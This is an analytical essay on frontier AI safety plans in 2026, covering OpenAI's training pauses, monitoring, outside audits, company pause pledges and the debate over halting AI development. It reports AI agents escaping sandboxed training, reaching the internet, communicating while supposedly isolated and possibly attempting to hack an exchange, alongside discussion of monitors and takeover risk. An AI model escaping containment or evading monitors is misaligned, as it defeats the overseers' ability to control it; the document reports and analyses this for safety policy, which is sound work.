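OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them with attacks and extend its monitoring. OpenAI made this public on 18 August, after the pause had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). At that point, its largest planned reinforcement learning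 run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards.

OpenAI, by contrast, paused much of its work with Astra because the model's skill at cyberattacks might have reached the level OpenAI calls critical. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model because of cyber risk. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has required the company to have safeguards in place during the development of any model that reaches the critical level, even if it never plans to release the model.

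With the hold on Astra, OpenAI therefore kept a promise it had made 16 months earlier, but the two-week pause seems to have been improvised. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed a broader approach than its framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Stein-Perlman had asked companies to decide in advance which warning signs would trigger which safeguards. OpenAI had done so for dangerous skills, but apparently not for agents that break out of a test.

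Anthropic told Axios that its own safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary. But 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which Claude models had also reached real systems outside the test. A testing partner had set up the network wrongly. The two companies affected noticed nothing until Anthropic warned them. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, and paused training it considered non-essential.

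### The second pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent was training on a task that involved searching for information. It was not supposed to have internet access, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the work.

Under the procedure OpenAI had announced in August, staff should pause a run at once if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If the rule covered this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allowed. The 35-second halt system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* came later and would not have helped staff decide any sooner.

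This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models altogether, until 1 October. ChatGPT and its developer services kept running. Before resuming, OpenAI wanted to confirm that it had closed the gap and to attack the system again. It added blocks at two independent layers. It also abandoned the training run in which the escape happened, because the model had broken out even though its training already penalised such behaviour, and planned a new run with more alignment measures. Bowman's bumpers strategy calls for much the same response, although here the alarm came from a monitor rather than an audit of the model.

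OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published three weeks after training resumed, describes how the company used its strongest models to look for ways out of its new offline training environment. The models found several, including new routes to the internet and ways for supposedly isolated agents to communicate.

Kahn concluded that the August improvements had not been enough. He also noted evidence from the research group Transluce that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, so the known escape may not have been the only one. OpenAI has not ruled out further pauses.

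### How the pauses compare with the plans

| Pause | Length | What stops | What prompts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | 11 days | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Another escape |
| Hobbhahn's company | Three months at most | Whatever the safety plan requires | The company's advance agreement to a plan |
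| Plan C | Most of a lead of 1 to 12 months | Work that makes models generally more capable | Models reach the handoff minimum |

OpenAI's two pauses add up to about 25 days, a little over a quarter of the delay that the company in Hobbhahn's plan would accept. The actual delay could be longer, since the largest run was on hold for more than two weeks, or shorter, since other research continued during the first pause. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research.

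The pauses also had a much narrower purpose than the one in Plan C. Greenblatt and Larsen want a company to stop improving its models so that those models can spend months on safety research. OpenAI instead switched its best models off in September. Micah Carroll, who leads its preparations for self-improving AI, said they would stay off until the company had hardened its systems further. In the earlier example of a company with a six-month lead, five months of safety research during a pause, with strong AI help, were worth about 25 months of ordinary research, while 11 days without that help would be worth only about 11 days.

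OpenAI deserves some credit for showing that a leading company can stop its most important work at short notice. Many people had doubted that any company would. But OpenAI restarted once it had repaired the fault, and pausing for repairs doesn't commit a company to slowing down. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI would do if nothing had visibly broken but its models had become capable enough to trigger the pause in Plan C.

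Anthropic and OpenAI would both rather slow down together than alone. In June 2026 Anthropic's research arm argued that the world should keep open the option of slowing or pausing AI development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. In October OpenAI called for companies to set the pace together, with governments changing the incentives. It has since proposed a series of shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Each developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing the next limit. OpenAI wants the first check to be on how well people can monitor a model, but it hasn't said where the limit should be or how a company would pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

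Clymer would approve, since he most wants a coordinated pause. The plans also cover what a company should do if its rivals refuse to pause, and neither company has promised to give up a lead in that case.

### Promises to stop, and the exceptions to them

By 2025 a promise to halt development was a standard part of company safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes it as a commitment to stop if dangerous capabilities emerge before the company has the right safeguards. However, the three leading companies all made their commitments depend partly on what rivals do.

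In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework says the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, allows weaker safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

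The reasoning behind these exceptions works better for misuse than for misalignment. Suppose a careless company's model carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If the danger is that a terrorist will ask it for help, a second unprotected model adds little risk, because the terrorist can already use the first. But if the danger is that the model itself is misaligned, a second model with an independent 10% risk raises the total to 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The plans are mainly about misalignment, so a rival's carelessness is a poor justification for the exceptions.

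OpenAI's last condition should prevent a race to the bottom between two companies, since each would have to stay stricter than the other. But one very careless developer could still lower everyone's standards to slightly above its own. OpenAI's leaders can also reject the recommendations of the internal Safety Advisory Group that oversees the framework, although a board committee oversees their decisions.

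Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause before the pledge had ever caused a long delay. The change may have been honest, since a company that expects to break a promise should say so beforehand. But the pledge was mainly useful for a time when pausing would hurt the company, and that time may have come by November.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under two new laws, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. It applies to OpenAI's released models, but to internal models only where the risk comes from AI getting around human oversight. The July attack came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a framework centred on released models would leave out much of the danger.

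### Anthropic's threshold for accelerating research

Anthropic's current policy sets a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress, whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on anything it had observed from current ones.

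Others had reached this conclusion before Anthropic did. Cotra read METR's report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the line for "dramatic acceleration", as Mowshowitz noted the day before the filing. METR's finding about the early warning threshold appeared on 5 November. Anthropic may have been about to reach the same conclusion anyway, but the order of events suggests that outside scrutiny at least led it to do so sooner.

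Meeting the threshold changes less than it would have under the old policy. Anthropic recommends SL4 security at this stage, but only as advice to the industry. It has committed to monitoring how it uses AI and publishing risk reports, but since February it has had no general pledge to stop training if its safeguards fall behind. Hobbhahn and Clymer both think a company's priorities have to change once AI accelerates research, whereas Anthropic's policy mainly requires the company to explain more at that point.

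### What the companies' own plans contain

Hobbhahn wanted companies to publish their full plans, including how much risk their leaders accept. Google DeepMind's closest equivalent is a paper of more than 100 pages from April 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at most mental tasks, and describes such AI as plausible by 2030. Google DeepMind would first try to prevent misalignment by training an aligned model, using AI to help people judge answers they couldn't judge alone. It would then monitor the model and restrict its access to other systems, in case the training had failed.

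Google DeepMind's approach assumes that AI abilities will improve without very large sudden jumps, so researchers can test safeguards on one generation of models before the next arrives. It favours measures that the company could add quickly to its current systems, which suits short timelines. Most of these measures also appear in Hobbhahn's first layer. But Google DeepMind gives no schedule and sets no level of risk at which it would stop. It also leaves aside the dangers of competition between developers, which determine how much time there will be for this work.

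OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out procedures for three stages: research, internal use and public release. At each stage, OpenAI relies on a different mixture of alignment, isolation, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

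During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it thinks alignment alone can't yet prevent harm, a view that agrees with the case for AI control. When staff start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI then relies on alignment tests and monitoring instead of isolation. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this move to internal use a major change in the danger. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

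OpenAI organises the document around the three stages and its response to incidents. It has no section on handing safety research to AI, on how the company would use a lead, or on what it would do if alignment proved too hard. Much of the content stems from the July attack, after which OpenAI tightened its requirements for training, testing and release. A reader would learn a lot about how OpenAI contains a model this year but very little about how the company expects to reach superintelligence safely.

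### The dispute over Google DeepMind's roadmap

In an online exchange in 2026, a critic told Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind that the company had no plan or roadmap for misaligned superintelligence and should say so loudly, inside the company and in public, even if it had good reasons for not having one. The critic argued that the company's leaders could then decide to produce a plan, or cite the lack of one when arguing against a race.

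Shah replied that this kind of planning matches his experience of moderate projects (up to about ten person-years of research), but not of large, complex and important ones. He also pointed to the April 2025 paper, which discusses the risks and the measures against them in some detail.

The critic offered to bet at 10 to 1 that the largest research programmes, such as the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project, had started with a rough roadmap. The details might have changed a great deal later, the critic argued, but people knew early on which problems were central and had a list of things to try. The critic wanted a set of core technical problems and some plausible solutions for superintelligence, even if researchers ended up discarding all of them. An AI-written summary of the paper had shown only analysis of less capable systems.

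Shah said that by that standard the paper "totally" contains a plan. He recommended its chapter on misalignment, especially the part about using AI to help people supervise AI. But he thought the critic was using the word "plan" very differently from most people in AI safety. He didn't expect the paper to change the critic's mind, since he and his colleagues hadn't written it for such a reader.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as a plan, and Karnofsky made a similar distinction between a plan and a playbook in 2023. Shah is right that nobody can schedule discoveries, but the critic asked for less than that, and the historical examples support the request. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of producing bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work, but its leaders knew they needed the material. Alignment researchers disagree about what the central problem is,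 which makes a roadmap harder to write and a public list of candidate problems more useful.

The critic's strongest point, regardless of the definition, is that the paper concentrates on AI at about the level of top human experts while Google DeepMind is working toward systems beyond that. The company might reasonably expect AI to help with the later problems, as most of the plans do. It would then need to say what has to be true before it relies on that help, a question Clymer, Carlsmith and Greenblatt try to answer.

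### What outside evaluators could see

Some outside checking began before the escapes. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk from agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

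METR also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR also doubts the value of the staff survey Anthropic relied on, because METR's own research shows how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

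METR found that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

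The public wording was accurate, but the small difference of 0.03 mattered because Anthropic recommends stronger security for the whole industry once the speed-up reaches 2. A reader of the public report would have thought the company was safely below that level, while METR's own later estimate was far too uncertain to show whether the speed-up was above or below it.

METR could not have noticed this without access to the private version. The terms of such access vary a good deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing. Still, readers who know that a company can veto reviews have to wonder whether less favourable ones exist, or whether reviewers soften their wording to avoid a veto.

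For the November assessment of research acceleration, METR had much more data and better terms. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to take a great deal on trust, but they can see from the table roughly how much. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggested that Congress subpoena the full report.

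OpenAI now has outside assessors too. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. The arrangements include a secure workplace on site, talks with employees, a way to settle disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Apollo Research had asked for this kind of access, and Bowman had asked for trusted outside judges. There are now a few such organisations, but developers keep using the same ones. METR alone has worked with four of the largest developers, so a blind spot at METR would affect most of the checks on the industry.

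### The auditors due by the end of 2026

Government pressure has produced a wider commitment. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. The agreement put into practice voluntary commitments that companies had signed with President Trump on 29 September, while OpenAI's training was stopped for the second time.

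Earlier dealings with the government were less open. The large companies met officials at the White House in August to clear up confusion about regulation of their most capable models, but the government kept the resulting rules private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

The agreement covers companies that had shown little interest in volunteering for outside review. SpaceX is the most important addition because of xAI's poor record. But hiring an auditor is much easier than giving one useful access. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on one question, with the company's cooperation. An auditor hired in late December will have had almost no time to look at anything.

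With METR's published reviews, Anthropic has come close to the outside audit of risk assessments that Stein-Perlman wanted. Whether the other five do too depends largely on what their auditors may examine and whether anyone outside the company will read the findings. The government's minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

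## The objection that minimal plans make an unacceptable risk seem normal

Researchers who propose minimal plans admit that a company could follow one fully and still run a large risk of catastrophe. Some critics think researchers shouldn't write such plans at all, because advice on running an unacceptable risk more carefully helps make the risk seem acceptable.

Their argument needs four premises:

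- The plans accept a chance of catastrophe of 10% or more.
- Advice at that level of risk lends legitimacy to the companies that impose it on everyone else.
- A company can refuse to build such AI, and governments can halt it.
- Planning for less than a halt makes a halt less likely.

If all four premises are true, researchers should demand a halt and stop planning for anything less. The argument needs the last premise because without it, researchers could both call for a halt and advise companies on what to do until one comes.

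### How much risk the plans accept

Most minimal plans don't say how much risk would remain if a company followed them, but the researchers who wrote them give high estimates of AI risk elsewhere. Greenblatt and Lifland put the risk of AI takeover at 45% and 75%, respectively, if companies simply race. In a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, Shlegeris put it at about 35% over the next ten years. The survey collected answers in February 2026 from 59 people about to attend a summit on threats to humanity's survival. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

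Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people now alive in expectation, with around a 25% chance of extinction. Shlegeris mostly agrees. Combined with his estimate of a 35% risk of takeover, those guesses imply about a 9% chance of extinction and 1.4 billion expected deaths.

Other experts are far less worried. A commenter on the survey cited a forecasting tournament in which estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding the lowest and highest 5% of answers. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task, so most thought the chance was below 10%. The first premise is therefore true of many people who write minimal plans but not of AI researchers in general. Plan writers still can't easily dismiss the objection, because it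 is based on their own estimates.

*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a race to superintelligence carries at least a 10% risk of going badly even on fairly hopeful assumptions, because several things must all go right and it is hard to be more than 90% confident that they all will. For example, someone who is 98% sure of each of six independent conditions should put the chance that at least one fails at about 11%. The philosopher William MacAskill answered that he wants people to try many approaches at once, not bet everything on the race. He thinks that relying entirely on a halt is closer to a single bet.

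### The comparison with nuclear power

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call accepting even a 10% chance of extinction from AI "wholly inconsistent with how we manage other risks". They point out that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. On those figures, the expected deaths are 800 million from AI (a 10% chance of killing 8 billion people) and at most 8 from a nuclear accident (a 0.1% chance of killing 8,000).

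American regulators' benchmark for nuclear reactors is less than one accident that seriously damages the core per 10,000 years of operation. Shlegeris expects AI companies to run a 10% or 20% risk of takeover each year, which is at least 1,000 times as high. Core damage also often kills few people or none. For example, the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979 with no known deaths.

This comparison has limits. Engineers can base the reactor figure on how often pumps and valves fail, whereas the AI figures are guesses by people who disagree enormously. Refusing to license a reactor also doesn't cause somebody else to build a worse one, but if an AI company refuses to go ahead, a less careful rival may do so instead. One company therefore can't bring the total risk down to a nuclear standard by applying that standard to itself, though governments acting together could. This makes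 the comparison a better argument for an international agreement than for a rule that one company adopts alone.

Nuclear weapons may also be a better comparison for AI than reactors. Governments never held their weapons to the standard they set for nuclear power, because they thought they were in a race. This helps explain why they might tolerate a 10% risk from AI, but it is a poor reason for anyone else to tolerate it.

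People outside MIRI also think the risk may be too high. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports on the institute's survey about AI and national security, in which 61% of respondents thought the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI.

### Whether advice gives companies cover

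Critics made the second premise's charge before most of the plans existed. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) accused safety researchers of endorsing responsible scaling policies, the first company safety frameworks, much more loudly than they voiced their private belief that AI development should already have stopped. Leahy and Alfour thought this misled everyone else about what the field believed. They added that researchers who felt they could say only what was politically respectable were themselves the people who decided what was respectable.

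Paul Christiano, one of the researchers they criticised, replied that he often says the risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly. He usually adds that this would be costly and politically difficult, and that he expects such coordination to require clearer evidence of danger.

Greenblatt called the post misleading. He pointed out that "pause" can mean several things, and that stopping only the largest training runs might not help much if companies kept buying chips for a later race. He thought a sufficient pause would be more like asking Nvidia and the chip maker TSMC to mostly shut down. He also thought that scaling policies could bring the risk below 5% if a regulator required them and companies carried them out well, partly because the policies would sometimes force companies to stop. Someone who believed that could honestly prefer them to a pause.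 But the policies companies adopted were voluntary, and Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause, so Greenblatt's estimate doesn't apply to the policies that exist now.

A more modest criticism was better received in the same discussion. One commenter said that the evaluation group promoting scaling policies had called them a practical middle ground without ever arguing against stopping, which could suggest to readers that a halt wasn't worth discussing. Greenblatt agreed that the group should have said its conclusion wasn't entirely obvious. So even if nobody lies, advice can make a risk seem normal by leaving out the option its author would prefer.

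*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* warns that companies use alignment research to look safety-conscious, which helps them avoid stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* argues that leniency toward AI companies stops stronger norms from forming. Its example is He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who edited the genes of embryos that became babies. Leading figures put far more pressure on him than anyone has put on AI companies, and the international reaction was much faster. But he was easy to condemn because he had no large industry behind him and no country feared losing a race to produce edited babies.

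Plan writers can reply that their advice is conditional. Hobbhahn tells a company what to do if it insists on building human-level AI by 2027, much as a needle exchange helps people who are going to inject drugs anyway. But drug users mostly endanger themselves, while an AI company endangers everyone, so its adviser has more reason than a needle exchange does to say plainly that the company shouldn't be doing this. Hobbhahn, Greenblatt and Larsen come close to saying so when they warn how much danger would remain.

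Warnings like these help only if they reach people. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz expects that most people will never read Plan A and will reduce it to a few sentences, starting with the claim that AI development should slow down. People might likewise reduce a minimal plan to the news that a company has a safety plan. A writer worried about this could state the remaining risk in the first sentence, which a summary is most likely to keep.

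Talking to AI companies may also have helped the people who want to stop them. One commenter on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* argued that campaigners get some of their credibility from the chief executives who publicly acknowledge the danger. If Meta and Nvidia had led the field instead, the commenter argued, they would have dismissed the danger as science fiction. Another commenter thought researchers would have taken the danger just as seriously anyway, once AI became capable enough to impress them.

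### MIRI's proposals for a halt

MIRI has described in some detail how a halt could work. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rate how much of each main risk they involve:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop AI development, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
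| US National Project: the US government races to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: private companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage: countries slow one another by threatening to attack AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means that harmful conditions become permanent, for example under a stable worldwide dictatorship. Barnett and Scher consider the risk unacceptable in every scenario except the first, in which AI progress halts until researchers have good reason to believe that it can resume safely. The halt might last decades.

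The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping AI development. Its proponents think even people who see no need to stop yet should agree that humanity ought to be able to. This makes the Off Switch easier to ask for than a halt, and a government could begin work on it without deciding who is right about the risk.

These ratings are the judgement of two people who already favour a halt, though they acknowledge that it would be difficult to carry out and isn't a complete strategy. The low ratings also apply only if countries achieve a halt, so they don't show how dangerous the world would be if researchers devoted all their effort to a halt and failed to get one.

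Most minimal plans belong in the Light-Touch scenario, which Barnett and Scher call "extremely unsafe". Yet many of the roughly 400 research questions they list concern the scenarios they oppose. These questions include how companies could protect model weights and research secrets, and which safety research a US National Project should assign to its AI first. Hobbhahn and Clymer try to answer similar questions. MIRI's own agenda therefore includes planning for outcomes short of a halt, although Barnett and Scher clearly say they want a halt and also ask how each scenario could switch to one.

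Scher and colleagues go further and include the text of a draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computing each training run could use, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the coalition would have to approve the training and monitor it.
- Below 10²², anyone could train a model without permission.

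The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit would allow. As algorithms improve, the limit becomes less effective because the same amount of computing produces a more capable model. The treaty would therefore restrict some research as well.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would track down existing chips, follow new ones from the factory and check what people use them for. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI.

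Scher and colleagues list serious drawbacks of the treaty. The world would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and some of the new powers could help an authoritarian government. They think the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they say the political will for it doesn't exist.

The third premise is therefore only half true. Any one company can refuse, but its refusal may achieve little. By MIRI's own estimate, even if the whole United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it might last a couple of years before the next country caught up. A worldwide halt would achieve far more, but no single government can order one.

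Political will can change. By mid-2026, Segerie counted 40 members of the US Congress who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. That is still only about 7% of Congress. A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation?* thought recent momentum favoured a shutdown more than the managed slowdown in Plan A, and asked why campaigners didn't use it to push for one.

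### Whether a shutdown would last

The advantage of Plan S, the full shutdown, is its simple rule that no one trains new AI until there is very strong agreement that it would be a good idea. Plan A requires officials to keep making fine judgements about which systems are safe, and it lets companies keep up their momentum. One supporter of Plan S thought Plan A makes sense only if governments turn out to be surprisingly competent, and mentioned human cloning and, to some extent, nuclear power as technologies that societies have held back.

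In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen written out. He thinks an honest investigation would probably conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods. But he doesn't think attempting Plan A would be completely fatal, because it might still lead to Plan S.

The people behind Plan A don't dismiss a shutdown either. Kokotajlo told a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan S is a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". Lifland ranks it below Plan A but well above Plans B, C and D. He accepts that its first stage would be simpler and harder to get wrong.

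His main worry is that the agreement would break down. He estimates a 35–40% chance that an international slowdown or pause would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years, with a wide margin of error. If that rate stayed constant, the chance would be about 60% after ten years and 85% after twenty, so a halt that needs decades would probably fail before it achieved its purpose. The rate might well drop, though, if the agreement survived its early years and countries got used to it.

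Lifland also thinks that time under Plan A is more useful than time under Plan S, because researchers can use better AI for safety work and study systems closer to the dangerous ones. If a deal collapsed after three years, Plan A would have produced more alignment research than Plan S. Supporters of a shutdown reply that the AI available under Plan A isn't good at the work that limits progress on alignment, and that getting closer to dangerous systems makes a collapse worse. Some evidence supports their first point, since the best safety research done by AI so far has been on problems that people already knew how to measure.

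One proposal for making a shutdown last would also destroy much of the chip industry. Governments would close the most advanced factories, dismantle their chipmaking machines and break up the teams that know how to build those machines. Anyone who left the agreement would then need years to catch up. Kokotajlo thought this could plausibly be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more if everyone else had given theirs up.

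Even a shutdown that eventually failed would buy some time, which both sides agree is better than racing. Lifland's doubts are therefore a reason to prefer Plan A to Plan S, but not to prefer a minimal plan to either.

### What became of the 2024 plan

The fourth premise, that minimal plans make a halt less likely, is the hardest to test. Some of the best evidence comes from the safety field's recent history. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a retrospective published in April by one of the people who first proposed responsible scaling policies, describes the strategy many researchers followed in mid-2024.

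They would gain time, mainly through voluntary promises by companies to stop if their models became dangerous. They would then get safety research from AI that could double or triple research productivity, using methods that didn't have to work on much smarter AI. Finally, they would turn that research into technical and political solutions. This step got the least attention, and many people hoped to improvise it.

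The strategy assumed that halting AI in the near future was infeasible, so researchers put their effort into Anthropic, tests for dangerous capabilities, and alignment and control methods for existing models. According to *Have we already lost?*, the field largely carried out this plan. A commenter objected that the plan belonged to one cluster of researchers around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and that others had been working to keep other plans viable.

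The second part of *Have we already lost?* explains what went wrong. Most companies' policies turned out weaker than Anthropic's, and Anthropic then loosened its own. Ambitious technical research, including work on understanding models' internal workings, didn't produce major benefits. Anthropic came to employ more than half of the field's talent, adjusted for skill, and the author thinks the safety community no longer really exists independently of the company. Commenters called this an exaggeration, especially for people who work on policy and public opinion. The author still doesn't think the field has lost, partly because improvised alignment methods have worked better than expected and the American public is very sceptical of AI.

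This history gives the critics a good deal of support. Researchers judged a halt infeasible, spent about two years on promises that companies could withdraw, and then watched companies withdraw or weaken them. If they had spent more of that time on an Off Switch, governments would now be better prepared for a halt. A field that depends on one company for most of its jobs may also find it harder to say that company should close.

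It doesn't show that a campaign for a halt would have worked. The author also blames AI progress that was faster than the plan allowed for and an American administration that openly opposed AI safety, and a campaign for a halt would have faced both. The moderate strategy also didn't silence everyone else. Leahy and Alfour were demanding a halt in 2023, and tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence in late 2025.

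### Whether moderate plans displace stronger ones

The February 2026 survey asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources. Respondents most often chose advocacy, policy, and pressure on companies, along with relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. One respondent wanted a separate category for slowing or pausing AI and would have given it much more resources.

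These people would probably not have put advocacy first if moderate plans had persuaded them that companies could manage the risk by themselves. But the question was about where extra resources would help most, and they may have chosen advocacy because the field had neglected it for years. In that case, their answers would be evidence that technical work and advice to companies had crowded out advocacy.

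The sample also makes the survey hard to interpret. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* thought the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety, and that the organisers had given them influential memos to read first. The organisers agreed that they had selected people concerned about such risks, but doubted that the memos had much effect. Another commenter listed MIRI and the campaign group Pause AI among the groups that the survey might represent poorly. Support for a halt could therefore be stronger in the field as a whole than among the guests.

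Segerie offers more direct evidence that people tone down what they say. He reports that think tank staff discuss catastrophic risks freely with him, but almost all of their organisations obscure the subject in public. His own organisation once removed the page about risks from its website to look more respectable, which he now considers a mistake. About ten groups, most of which had signed a call for limits on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risks. They hoped this would give them access to officials who might otherwise stop reading.

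These are one person's observations, and they concern lobbying rather than plans for companies. But they show how a moderate message can replace a stronger one without anyone changing their mind. Each group has a sensible reason to be tactful with its own audience, and as a result nobody tells officials about the danger.

How much displacement matters depends on how likely a halt is. Suppose the risk of takeover is 45% without a halt and 15% with one, and that a minimal plan would cut the 45% to 40%. If the chance of a halt is 10%, the total risk without the plan is 42%. Publishing the plan would then be worthwhile even if it eliminated any chance of a halt, because the risk would fall to 40%. If the chance of a halt is 30%, the total risk without the plan is 36%, and publishing the plan would do more harm than good if it reduced that chance to less than 16%.

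The result also depends on how much the plan achieves. If companies adopt so little of it that the risk falls only from 45% to 44%, the plan increases the overall risk if it also lowers the chance of a halt from 10% to below 7%. Companies' record since 2024 makes it quite plausible that the benefit would be this small. The reply that some reduction is better than none is therefore sound only when a halt is unlikely or the reduction is fairly large. As political interest in a halt grows, plan writers have more reason to worry about making one less likely.

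### How to tell harm reduction from normalisation

If the advice in minimal plans reduces harm, companies should be adopting safeguards sooner than they otherwise would. If it gives them an excuse for taking the risk, they should be citing it when they oppose stricter laws. Researchers could look for evidence of both effects in companies' lobbying letters and testimony. OpenAI's monitoring is weak evidence for either one, because the company expanded it in response to its own agents' misbehaviour. The advice may not have had much influence.

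Several of the plan writers have become less comfortable with the risk over time, whereas normalisation should have made them more comfortable. Shlegeris now puts more weight on demanding large sacrifices from companies, and the AI Futures Project has called for an industry-wide pause. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt says that something like Plan A is worth pushing for even though it probably won't happen. Hobbhahn at first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right, then decided that this only showed how hard the problem was. But all of them work outside the AI companies. A fairer test would include researchers who took jobs at the companies, and compare what they said about a halt before and after they joined.

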